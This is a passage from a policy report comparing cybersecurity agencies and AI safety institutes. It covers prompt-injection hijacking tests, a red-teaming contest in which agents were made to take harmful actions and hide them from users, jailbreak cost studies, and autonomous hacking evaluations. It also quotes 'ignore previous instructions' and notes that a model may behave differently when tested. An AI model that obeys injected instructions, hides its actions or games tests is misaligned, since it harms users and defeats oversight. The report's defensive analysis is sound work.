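Some companies combine limits on the system with attempts to protect the model. Microsoft (2025) uses hardened standing instructions, a technique called Spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart, and detection tools. The NCSC's argument is compatible with such techniques, because they make attacks less likely to work. David C is more sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also warns buyers to beware of any product that promises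 to stop prompt injection. Logs are more promising, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds.

For some uses, none of this will be enough, and the NCSC advises that a language model may then be the wrong tool. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, because companies are now building language models into most kinds of software. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL and few were protected. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults spread.

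The American centre also treats containment as part of the solution. Its request for information on agent security, published in the Federal Register (2026), lists least privilege and zero trust among the measures organisations already use, alongside newer ones such as training a model to rank instructions by source.

### The institutes' tests of hijacking

CAISI's hijacking tests show that a good result can be misleading. The centre used AgentDojo, an open framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and encounters text containing instructions for a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

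CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Testers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in the office environment, one of four in the test. They tried these attacks on the remaining office tasks, where the best one succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. CAISI also wrote extra scenarios, in which the agent often ran a program from an untrusted address or sent the user's files to a stranger.

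The model is old, so neither figure describes current models, but a company that had seen only the 11 per cent figure would have badly misjudged this one. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, and a test using those attacks will then mostly measure that training.

A public contest provided much more data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models. The UK institute and AI companies sponsored the contest, and staff of both institutes co-wrote the paper. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Contestants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. To win, they had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios its final answer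 also had to hide this from the user.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts, and beat every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of this seventeenfold difference, and models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, so the way developers train their models probably matters a lot. This supports the institutes' work on making models more resistant to attack. It also means that a company can make attacks many times less likely to succeed by choosing its model well.

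Other results favour the NCSC's view. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* puts more weight on using such contests to compare models.

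The percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. But contestants had only one turn, while a real attacker might build up to the harmful request over several messages. The models also date from 2025.

### What repeated attempts do to a good filter

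A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks is reliable against a single attempt but likely to fail against hundreds. If an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent, and on average five get through.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, filter stops 99% | Chance of at least one success, filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
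| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

If a filter is improved so that it lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps a lot if each attempt is slow or expensive, but very little if a program can make thousands overnight.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts rarely meet this condition. If a filter has a fixed set of gaps, an attacker who repeats one wording 500 times may fail every time, because that wording falls outside the gaps. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

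In CAISI's tests of five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, fewer than one series of 25 in a billion would have failed completely, but about a fifth did. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and repeating an attack helps little when the agent almost never completes the task. Repetition still raised the average, so a test that allows only one attempt will make an agent look safer than it is.

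Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If a provider closes an account after ten blocked requests, each account gives the attacker about a 9.6 per cent chance of success, and 500 attempts require 50 accounts. Someone who can get 50 accounts still has a 99.3 per cent chance overall, but many people will give up if each account requires a different identity document. Bans work less well against prompt injection because the attacker often has no account. A stranger who emails a company's agent can switch to another address.

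Monitoring reduces what an attacker gains from a successful attack. If a provider detects the attack and blocks the method within an hour, the attacker can use it only until then. That can protect a company whose agent was about to make a series of payments, but it doesn't help if the attacker needed only one answer and has already copied it.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK institute has beaten the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail result would no longer be useful to developers. Its red team instead measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. In the institute's December 2025 trends report, that time had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

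Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported in a talk that month that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Protection was very uneven, however. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get it to help with other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies attributed the improvement to investment, for example in separate programs that check a model's conversations for harmful content. He found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

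Progress since then is harder to see. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star reported that the institute's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Specialists got past the best safeguards of both dates within a working day. The six hours and the earlier seven come from different models and different kinds of request, so they don't prove that safeguards have stopped improving.

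Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. Six hours would probably stop someone acting on impulse, and most people couldn't match the red team's speed. But the delay would matter little to a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find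 one.

These prices apply to a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and skilled people can do better. A week later, FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote an article that mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The comparison between models is more informative than the prices, because an attacker can switch to the least protected model that can do the job. One developer's excellent safeguards therefore protect the public only while its model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

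### Reporting a bypass

Cybersecurity has a well-tested procedure for handling weaknesses that outsiders discover. The finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes after the vendor has had an agreed time to fix the product. In their joint post *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the NCSC and the UK's AISI examined how much of this procedure could work for AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report bypasses, including programmes that pay for reports.

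According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the joint advice is that a developer should state clearly what counts as a bypass, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting others to look, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The developer also needs sound basic security and enough staff to sort the reports. Having a disclosure programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. The two bodies left some difficult questions open, including how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where people use the model, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

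In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) doubt that the established procedure can work for AI at all. Co-author Jochen Stängler works at BSI, so the objection comes partly from inside a cybersecurity agency. An ordinary vulnerability is usually a well-defined bug in a particular program, and the vendor can fix it. The weaknesses of AI models are mostly known already and affect almost every model, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness with countless inputs. The vendor may have no fix when the agreed time runs out, and may not even be able to find the cause, which could lie in the training data, in a model it reused or in the code.

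The severity of a flaw is also hard to rate because it depends on where the system is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green. This is dangerous in a driverless car, but at a supermarket checkout it might only cause apples to be misidentified. They propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches so that developers can use them to strengthen the next version of their systems. An independent third party would oversee the reporting.

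Many companies have not yet reached this debate. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36 per cent offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, blame the companies more than the technology. They argue that developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, and can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google disagrees, saying such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require confidentiality agreements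 that bar researchers from publishing without consent, even after a fix, although Anthropic has a more open programme for hacking. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, their claim is compatible with the objection from Bieringer and colleagues. Like the operator of a spam filter, a developer can block a reported jailbreak and close variants of it without being able to prevent the next one. Reporting a jailbreak is therefore worthwhile even though it doesn't lead to a permanent fix.

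The proposals also differ less than the arguments do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that grades reports by a common standard, informs every affected company at once and hosts shared data for training filters. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has coordinated repairs between software vendors since 1988. Bieringer and colleagues also ask for shared data and an independent body. The main change needed is to the deadline, because publishing after a few months relies on the weakness being gone by then. For a jailbreak that still works, researchers could publish that it exists and how serious it is, but withhold the wording.

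### When containment is enough

Containment can be enough for a company's agent, because the agent can pay a false invoice or send out a file only through a tool, and the company can restrict that tool or require human approval. The company should take its records from the tools rather than from the agent's own account, since the contest's winners usually had to make the agent hide what it had done.

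Prompt injection is hard to contain in some tasks. An assistant that reads a manager's private email, opens messages from strangers and sends replies has everything an attacker needs, and removing any of these abilities makes it much less useful. The company then has to accept some risk, have a person approve the replies, or do without the assistant.

Containment fails when a user wants only dangerous information, such as instructions for producing a virus, because the developer has no later action to block. BSI's advice to minimise the model's rights to act therefore helps against prompt injection but does little against this kind of jailbreak.

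Developers of closed models can still use stronger safeguards, identity checks, bans and monitoring to make such answers take more time and money to get. Measuring the hours and dollars required is more useful here than listing permissions. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on these defenses, since users run the models themselves and can remove the safeguards.

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo the protection. A user with suitable data may therefore be able to put the knowledge back.

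## Whether to restrict hacking-capable models or harden their targets

Hacking skill is harder to remove from a model than knowledge about biological viruses, because fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. Governments worried about AI-assisted break-ins have therefore looked mainly at two other responses, which are to keep the most capable models away from attackers for a while or to get organisations to make their systems harder to break into. The first response concerns the models that safety institutes study, and the second concerns the systems that cybersecurity agencies protect.

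### What the agencies expected

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contains the most explicit forecasts. British intelligence analysts attach probability ranges to fixed terms, so readers can later check the forecasts' accuracy. "Almost certain" means at least about 95 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35, and "remote chance" about 5 at most.

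The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would make parts of an intrusion more effective and attacks more frequent. It thought it highly likely that this would come from better versions of familiar techniques rather than new kinds of attack. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. On the agency's probability scale, "unlikely" still means a chance of at least one in four. It expected skilled people to stay involved.

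ANSSI and BSI gave no such probabilities in early 2025. ANSSI's joint risk analysis mentioned AI-assisted attacks only in passing, and BSI doubted that AI could replace the expertise behind successful malware. The BSI and NCSC assessments therefore both depended on human skill remaining scarce.

The NCSC has since extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the agency now expects that by then attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. The headline of the agency's announcement, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which sounds more certain than "likely".

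### How the UK institute measures hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Each challenge tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers, where the model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

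The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the test The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It could not finish another test, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network,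 so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved, 16 steps on average | Not solved | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
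| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less on The Last Ones than the table suggests. The institute first reported 2 successes for GPT-5.5 and later reported 3.

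AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network.

The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete is also growing rapidly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures tasks by how long they take an expert and requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time rather than 50. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle 16-minute tasks. The task length that the best models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the institute's November 2025 estimate of every eight months. METR found a similar doubling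 time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't show how much further its ability extends. The institute had also set a low limit on the amount of text each model could process, to keep scores comparable.

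Testing hacking ability is itself risky. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations after the agents in its tests acted against real people. It resumed most of its work at the end of September with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). NCSC staff helped with the changes.

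### A hardened network falls

The institute addressed its main reservation by building Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, the NCSC reviewed the design, and the work took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run, using routes that the designers had not intended.

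*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run on the institute's range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

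The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get these results by asking. A simulated company is also smaller and tidier than a real one. Even so, the NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks now looks too cautious about what models can do. The forecast was about attackers, though, who would need to get past the safeguards or find an equally capable model without them. BSI's assumption that AI could hardly replace expertise has held up worse, because the models supplied the expertise.

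### How large the Mythos jump was

In April 2026 it was less clear whether Anthropic had good reason to hold its model back. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates two abilities that a successful attack needs and that the public debate had often merged. These are finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that uses a known flaw to do something the owner didn't allow.

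Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before the trend predicted a model that capable (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval of 1 to 5 months). Some people had concluded that the two models were equal, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

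The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to organisations that would search their own software, so the surge may reflect more searching rather than a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

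The new ability helped most with turning known flaws into attacks. This is awkward for defenders because a vendor makes a flaw known to everyone when it publishes a patch. Epoch AI expected that if the ability became widely available, organisations would have to install patches much faster.

Sceptics had a point about how much the models still relied on people. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) argued that the alarm had gone too far, although one person it quoted said that Mythos found more with vaguer instructions than earlier models had, which lowers the barrier for beginners. In Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users described the work that people still had to do. That was a fair description in May, but the Zero Energy runs in November needed no human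 direction once they had started.

### The case for hardening the targets

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published a joint statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked the leaders of organisations to do five things:

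- Limit access to systems and outside connections, and isolate whatever doesn't need to be online.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Restrict who can reach critical systems, and use strong authentication.
- Test response plans in advance, on the assumption that breaches will happen.

The agencies conceded that none of this was new, only more urgent. They also encouraged defenders to use AI, but did not ask any AI developer to test, delay or limit a model. The statement calls for products that are secure by design and ends with an appeal to "vendors", which could include AI companies, but it gives them no specific task. This omission makes some sense because the agencies have no powers over AI models, but it is still odd to warn about what frontier models will do without asking anything of the few companies that build them.

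The best argument for hardening is that it works whatever model the attacker uses. Once the pump manufacturer has disconnected an unused server, a criminal cannot reach it with an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using automated frameworks, written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so withholding the very best model would have prevented few of the attacks. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and basic maintenance could have stopped many of the attacks.

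Earlier that month, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two reports are compatible, since criminals can use AI to carry out more of their existing attacks without exploiting the new flaws. Neither report gives a count, so the size of the "marked rise" is unknown.

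The main weakness of hardening is that other people have to do it. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's server, the attacker loses an afternoon's work, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it while installing a patch, the hospital may have to cancel operations. Somebody must therefore test the patch, choose a quiet hour to install it and take responsibility. AI speeds up the technical part of that job, but the rest takes about as long as before.

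Zero Energy raises a harder problem, because its designers had followed many of the practices that agencies recommend. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told IT teams to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. This is the June advice with a much shorter deadline. It is probably still the best advice available, but an organisation that needs weeks to approve an update would have to change how it runs its systems to follow it.

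### The case for restricting the models

Some systems can't be repaired within hours at any reasonable price. A water company may only be able to update the computer that controls its pumps during an annual shutdown, and the maker of an older machine may have gone out of business. Delaying attackers' access to a hacking-capable model protects such systems more than a repair that arrives too late.

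Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, was meant to let defenders fix software before attackers had similar tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, describes it as "differential access", in which a few major technology companies got the model first so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Customers who install the repairs are also protected, even if they have never heard of the programme.

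The programme's value depends on how long competitors take to catch up. Anthropic estimated six to 18 months. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, as Axios noted in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits lasted longer, perhaps by a few months, if Epoch AI's index is right. Either way, one company's restraint causes little delay when a close rival doesn't also hold back.

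A government can bind several companies at once, and the United States tried this bluntly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had said it did not require licensing.

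The order shows that a state can stop the distribution of a closed model within days. It is poor evidence that doing so improves security, because most organisations cannot repair much in 19 days and defenders lost access to the models too. A restriction makes better use of the delay if it lets people repairing software keep using the model.

National controls also don't reach open-weight models from other countries. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap gives defenders time, but the UK institute had earlier estimated that open models were only months behind,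 and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Some restraint is appearing in China too. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills, because it did not want its open models to push the limits of hacking ability. China also proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and to restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. If Moonshot's removal works, it limits the hacking ability of a model that nobody could otherwise control after release. But further training might restore that ability, as with protein models, so independent tests would have to measure how much of it is gone.

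OpenAI has taken a middle course with GPT-6.2 Astra, selling it with safeguards against its use for hacking. Customers get most of the model's usefulness, but the safeguards work only as long as attackers can't find a jailbreak like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a head start is worth

A simple calculation, using repair times and probabilities invented for illustration, shows who benefits from a delay. Suppose a new model lets defenders find a set of flaws on day 0, and attackers get an equally good model *R* days later. An organisation that needs *P* days to repair its system is exposed for *P* − *R* days, or not at all if *R* is larger. The table compares head starts of zero, 23 days (the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's results for GPT-5.5) and about 180 days (the low end of Anthropic's estimate).

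| Illustrative system | Days to repair | Exposed days, no head start | Exposed days, 23-day head start | Exposed days, 180-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptops | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital server | 60 | 60 | 37 | 0 |
| Water pump controller | 365 | 365 | 342 | 185 |

A short head start is enough to harden the laptops, but the hospital needs a long one. Even a 180-day head start leaves the controller exposed for half a year, although restriction seems most attractive for that kind of system.

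If each exposed day brings an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a break-in, the chance that someone breaks into the controller before its repair is about 84 per cent without a head start. A head start of 23 days lowers it to 82 per cent, and one of 180 days to 60 per cent. If the water company instead takes the controller off the internet and this cuts the daily chance to 0.05 per cent, the total falls to about 17 per cent, even without a head start. For systems that are slow to repair, isolation can therefore matter more than any plausible delay, which supports putting the first of the Five Eyes agencies' five actions at the top of the list.

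The calculation overstates the benefit of restriction because it assumes that attackers learn nothing until they have the better model. Published patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In 2025 the NCSC already put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026, according to the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne. Organisations that install those patches quickly are safer than before, but slower ones now run software with more publicly known vulnerabilities.

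Restricting models and hardening their targets therefore depend on each other more than the debate suggests. The delay gained by restricting models helps only organisations that repair or isolate something during it. It helps most on well-run networks like Zero Energy, whose older defences still stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, and less at a company with an unsupported server on the open internet, which cheap open models already endanger.

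### Who gets the restricted model

Keeping a model from attackers also means choosing which defenders may use it. Germany's BSI initially had no access to Mythos Preview, although it advises German authorities and companies on the kind of attack the model could carry out. The UK institute had tested the model under its agreement with Anthropic and published the scores. BSI could read them and pass on the warning, but it could not use the model to test the software of German hospitals or ministries for vulnerabilities.

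Access to the restricted model matters more for some software than for others. When a large technology company uses the model to repair an operating system, a German hospital running that system gets the repair too. But such companies are unlikely to examine a program that a few German states commissioned for their land registries. Only BSI, the states or their supplier would have a reason to examine it, and each would need a suitable model.

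Less capable models can partly substitute for the best one. When the AI Security Institute ran several frontier models against a copy of its own systems, each found something worth repairing, and the institute thinks any recent language model is likely to help defenders. Epoch AI's doubts about the size of the jump in models' ability to find flaws support this view. An agency without the best model can therefore start work at once, but it will be slower to learn which flaws an attacker with that model could exploit to break in. It needs this information to decide which repairs are urgent.

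Each new user organisation adds people who could misuse the model and accounts that someone could steal. A cybersecurity agency that already handles secret information is a fairly safe addition, and it can pass findings on to thousands of organisations that should not all have the model themselves, so there is good reason to give such agencies access early. In April 2026, however, Anthropic decided who got access first, and the export-control order in June showed that the American government could also block access. Germany's new institute, DE-AISI, could negotiate access as its British counterpart does, but an agreement with a company would not prevent the American government from blocking it.

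In 2025, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. It thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that do not. A small water company is likely to fall behind even if BSI gets every model it asks for, because the company still needs someone to install the fixes.

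## What counts as proof that an AI system is acceptable

A small water company that buys an AI service to predict pump failures can't inspect the supplier's data centre or test its model, so it has to rely on someone else's evidence that the service is acceptable. Cybersecurity agencies look for controls that they can specify in writing and an auditor can check. Safety institutes look for measurements of the model and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is low enough.

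### How an audit reaches a verdict

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a security baseline for cloud services that use machine learning. It extends C5, the agency's general catalogue for cloud services, and customers usually need an audit report on each catalogue. The criteria AIC4 adds cover robustness, performance, reliability, data, explainability and bias.

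Criterion DM-02, for instance, covers access to training data. An auditor might ask for the provider's access rules, a list of everyone who can change the data, and the approvals for 25 accounts picked at random. If an approval is missing, the auditor records the gap and the customer decides whether it matters. According to BSI's *C5 introduction*, some audits cover only the day of the investigation, while others also check whether the provider met the criteria in the past. Past records are better evidence, because a provider can fix problems with its user accounts the week before an audit.

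Finding correct approvals for 25 accounts doesn't prove that every account has one. If 11 per cent of all accounts lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. Auditors are therefore inferring from a sample, as the institutes are when they test a model. Unlike old access records, which stay the same when an auditor reads them, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

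The UK published its voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which has 13 principles, in January 2025. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an assessor knows which provisions are compulsory for anyone claiming to follow it. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a standard, EN 304 223, which other countries can adopt.

The table gives examples from both documents, with the kind of evidence an assessor could accept.

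| Requirement | Possible evidence | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control access to training data (AIC4) | Access rules, account list, sampled approvals | Whether the data were sound to begin with |
| Include AI-specific attacks in risk management (AIC4) | A risk analysis that covers such attacks, and the resulting safeguards | Whether the safeguards stop a new attack |
| Analyse whether users need explanations of the AI's results (AIC4) | The written analysis and any measures taken | Whether the provider judged the need correctly |
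| Publish fingerprints of model files passed to others (UK code) | A fingerprint that matches the delivered file | Whether the model behaves well |
| Test security before release (UK code) | Test plan and results | How the system behaves outside the tests |

Checking a fingerprint takes minutes and gives a clear result, because it either matches the file or doesn't. Requirements about the model's behaviour are much less definite. In its explanation of the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI calls it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. The provider therefore analyses what could go wrong, takes measures and discloses their limits, and the auditor checks that it has done so. This helps customers who can interpret the disclosure, but it sets no maximum for how often the model may fail.

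### How a dangerous model can pass

A cloud provider could pass an AIC4 audit while renting out a chatbot that explains to anyone how to grow a dangerous virus. The criteria concern information security, so the provider could meet them by controlling access to its data, analysing the relevant attacks and documenting everything. The chatbot's answers would not breach the security of the provider or its customers.

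BSI warns that an AIC4 audit report doesn't make a service suitable for a particular use, and that customers have to assess and bear the remaining risk. The agency doesn't choose the auditors or read their reports, and there is no AIC4 certificate. A bank can probably manage under these conditions, but a water company may have nobody who can understand the report.

The AIC4 catalogue is also ageing, and BSI has decided not to update it while international work on criteria and test methods is still changing quickly. BSI wrote it mainly for techniques such as image classification and language processing with neural networks. It does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to train agents. AIC4 remains voluntary, while C5 is more current and, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, is a legal prerequisite for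 many service providers.

Institutes still have reason to want audits, because a good test result is worth much less without the access controls that an auditor checks.

### A safety case in outline

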